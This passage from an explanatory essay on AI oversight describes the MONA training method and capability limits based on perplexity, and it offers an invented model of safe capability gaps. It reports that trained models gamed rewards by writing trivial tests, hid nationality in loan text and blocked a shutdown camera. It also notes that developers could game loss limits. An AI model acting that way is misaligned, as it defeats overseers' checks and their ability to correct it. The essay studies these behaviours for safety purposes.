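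Farquhar, Shah and their colleagues tried this in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if it passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so easy that faulty programs passed. In the second, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loans, with a reward that favoured biased decisions. With ordinary training, it learned to hide the nationality in the rewritten text. The third was a simple grid world, based on an old thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong, in which a program pushed boxes into a hole and a camera was used to stop it after the first box. With ordinary training, the program learned to block the camera and push in more boxes. MONA prevented the cheating in all three settings without requiring the overseer to be able to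 detect it.

Some invented figures show why detection isn't necessary. Suppose an overseer scores thorough tests at 0.8 and trivial ones at 0.3, and the model's programs later pass 60 per cent of the thorough tests and 95 per cent of the trivial ones. Training on the pass rate favours the trivial tests. MONA favours the thorough ones, because the later pass rate doesn't count towards the reward for writing the tests. The overseer only needs to see that trivial tests aren't useful, and doesn't have to guess how the model would have exploited them.

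The evidence is still modest because the language-model settings had only two steps. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, so it wouldn't help if a planning service wrote the whole ten-year plan in one step.

MONA's main drawback is that it loses good strategies that overseers can't recognise. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, expert commentators at first took its most famous move for a mistake. If such experts had supplied the approval, training would have done little to teach the program that move, however many games it won. MONA therefore gives up some of the strength that Yudkowsky says a pivotal act needs. An AI trained this way can still exceed human ability, because it can think of steps that people would never have found but can see the point of once shown. There are many such steps if Christiano is right about checking, but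 fewer if Wentworth is.

Results can also influence the planning service through approval. Suppose the ministry notices that plans with more automation have led to better figures, and starts to score automation higher. The planning service is then learning from results again, with a delay, and the slow drift that Christiano described can resume. The ministry can't ignore results, because overseers who never learn from them will have poor foresight. It could require its reviewers to explain why a kind of step works before they score it higher.

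### Limiting how far AI gets ahead

AI companies could also keep the capability gap small by limiting the AIs that propose plans. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people. They want developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They argue that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). This is close to Yudkowsky's worry about plans.

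The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman didn't say where to set this threshold, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a comment on the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

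They suggest measuring progress by *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the word that actually comes next at position *i*, then over *N* words

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that always gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published the company's figures. He acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

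Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. The largest is that loss covers only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from text, and misses what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

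Kaplan also objects that developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports another objection from Anthropic's post, that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Kaplan would also track how capable a model is once all its training is finished, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

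The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shares several of these concerns but still favours the proposal. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives some real words a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. They expect outside auditors to notice anything so blatant, and worry more that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them. If the limit later failed or somebody stole the methods, AI could quickly catch up to nearly the level it would have reached without the limit. They still think the delay would be worth having and that companies could improve the standard over time.

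Shared limits would change how strong a plan has to be in Yudkowsky's dilemma. A pivotal act is necessary only if somebody will otherwise build AI that destroys the world. If every developer kept to a safe limit, no pivotal act would be necessary, and checkable plans would be strong enough. Yudkowsky answers in item 4 of his list that restraint by the leading developers only delays the danger while chips and algorithms keep improving and weaker groups catch up. The stock of unused methods that Larsen and colleagues describe would make catching up easier. So a limit would have to cover more than the leading companies, or last only until people can make stronger AI safe.

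The minister needs to know how much better the service is than her staff at foreseeing what a plan will do. Even a well-enforced limit on perplexity would not help her much with this, because a model's skill at predicting text is only loosely related to that gap. Kaplan's measure of evading monitoring is more relevant. It would be better still to record, for each new model, how often reviewers correctly predicted what its plans would do.

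### What places the threshold for a given task

The largest safe gap differs from task to task, and earlier formulas can show what it depends on. As before, *b* is the harmful share of proposals and *t* the share of good plans that reviewers accept. Let *R* be the largest harmful share they can tolerate among the plans they approve. The highest false approval rate they can afford is then

*f*\* = *t* × *R*/(1 − *R*) × (1 − *b*)/*b*

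How often they actually approve harmful plans depends on the gap *g*. As a rough model, suppose it follows the chess rating formula:

*f* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*h* − *αg*)/400))

Here *h* is the head start that the task gives to people who check plans, and *α* is how much each extra point of the proposer's ability helps a harmful plan to get past them. Setting *f* equal to *f*\* gives the threshold:

*g*\* = (*h* − 400 × log₁₀((1 − *f*\*)/*f*\*)) / *α*

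The table takes *t* as 90 per cent, *h* as 1,000 points and *α* as 1. All the figures are invented.

| Harmful share of proposals | Tolerable share among approved plans | Affordable false approval rate | Largest safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 8.2% | 580 points |
| 50% | 1% | 0.9% | 185 points |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 618 points |
| 99% | 1% | 0.009% | −615 points |

Where half the plans are harmful, people can accept a much larger gap if they can undo the damage and so tolerate more mistakes. In the last row the threshold is negative, so the reviewers would have to be far better than the proposer. This is item 30 expressed in numbers, and it follows from the assumption that nearly all plans for the task are deadly. If a complete test raised *h* to 2,000 points, the same reviewers could accept a gap of 385.

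For a power-line layout, *h* is large because a computer can simulate every failure the engineers care about. For control software, *h* depends on how much a regional trial reveals. For a ten-year strategy, nobody knows *h*, but a ministry could estimate it by using services of different abilities to plant faults in old plans, then counting how many faults its staff miss. Nobody has old plans for a pivotal act, so *h* and *b* would both be guesses, and Yudkowsky and his critics have guessed very differently.
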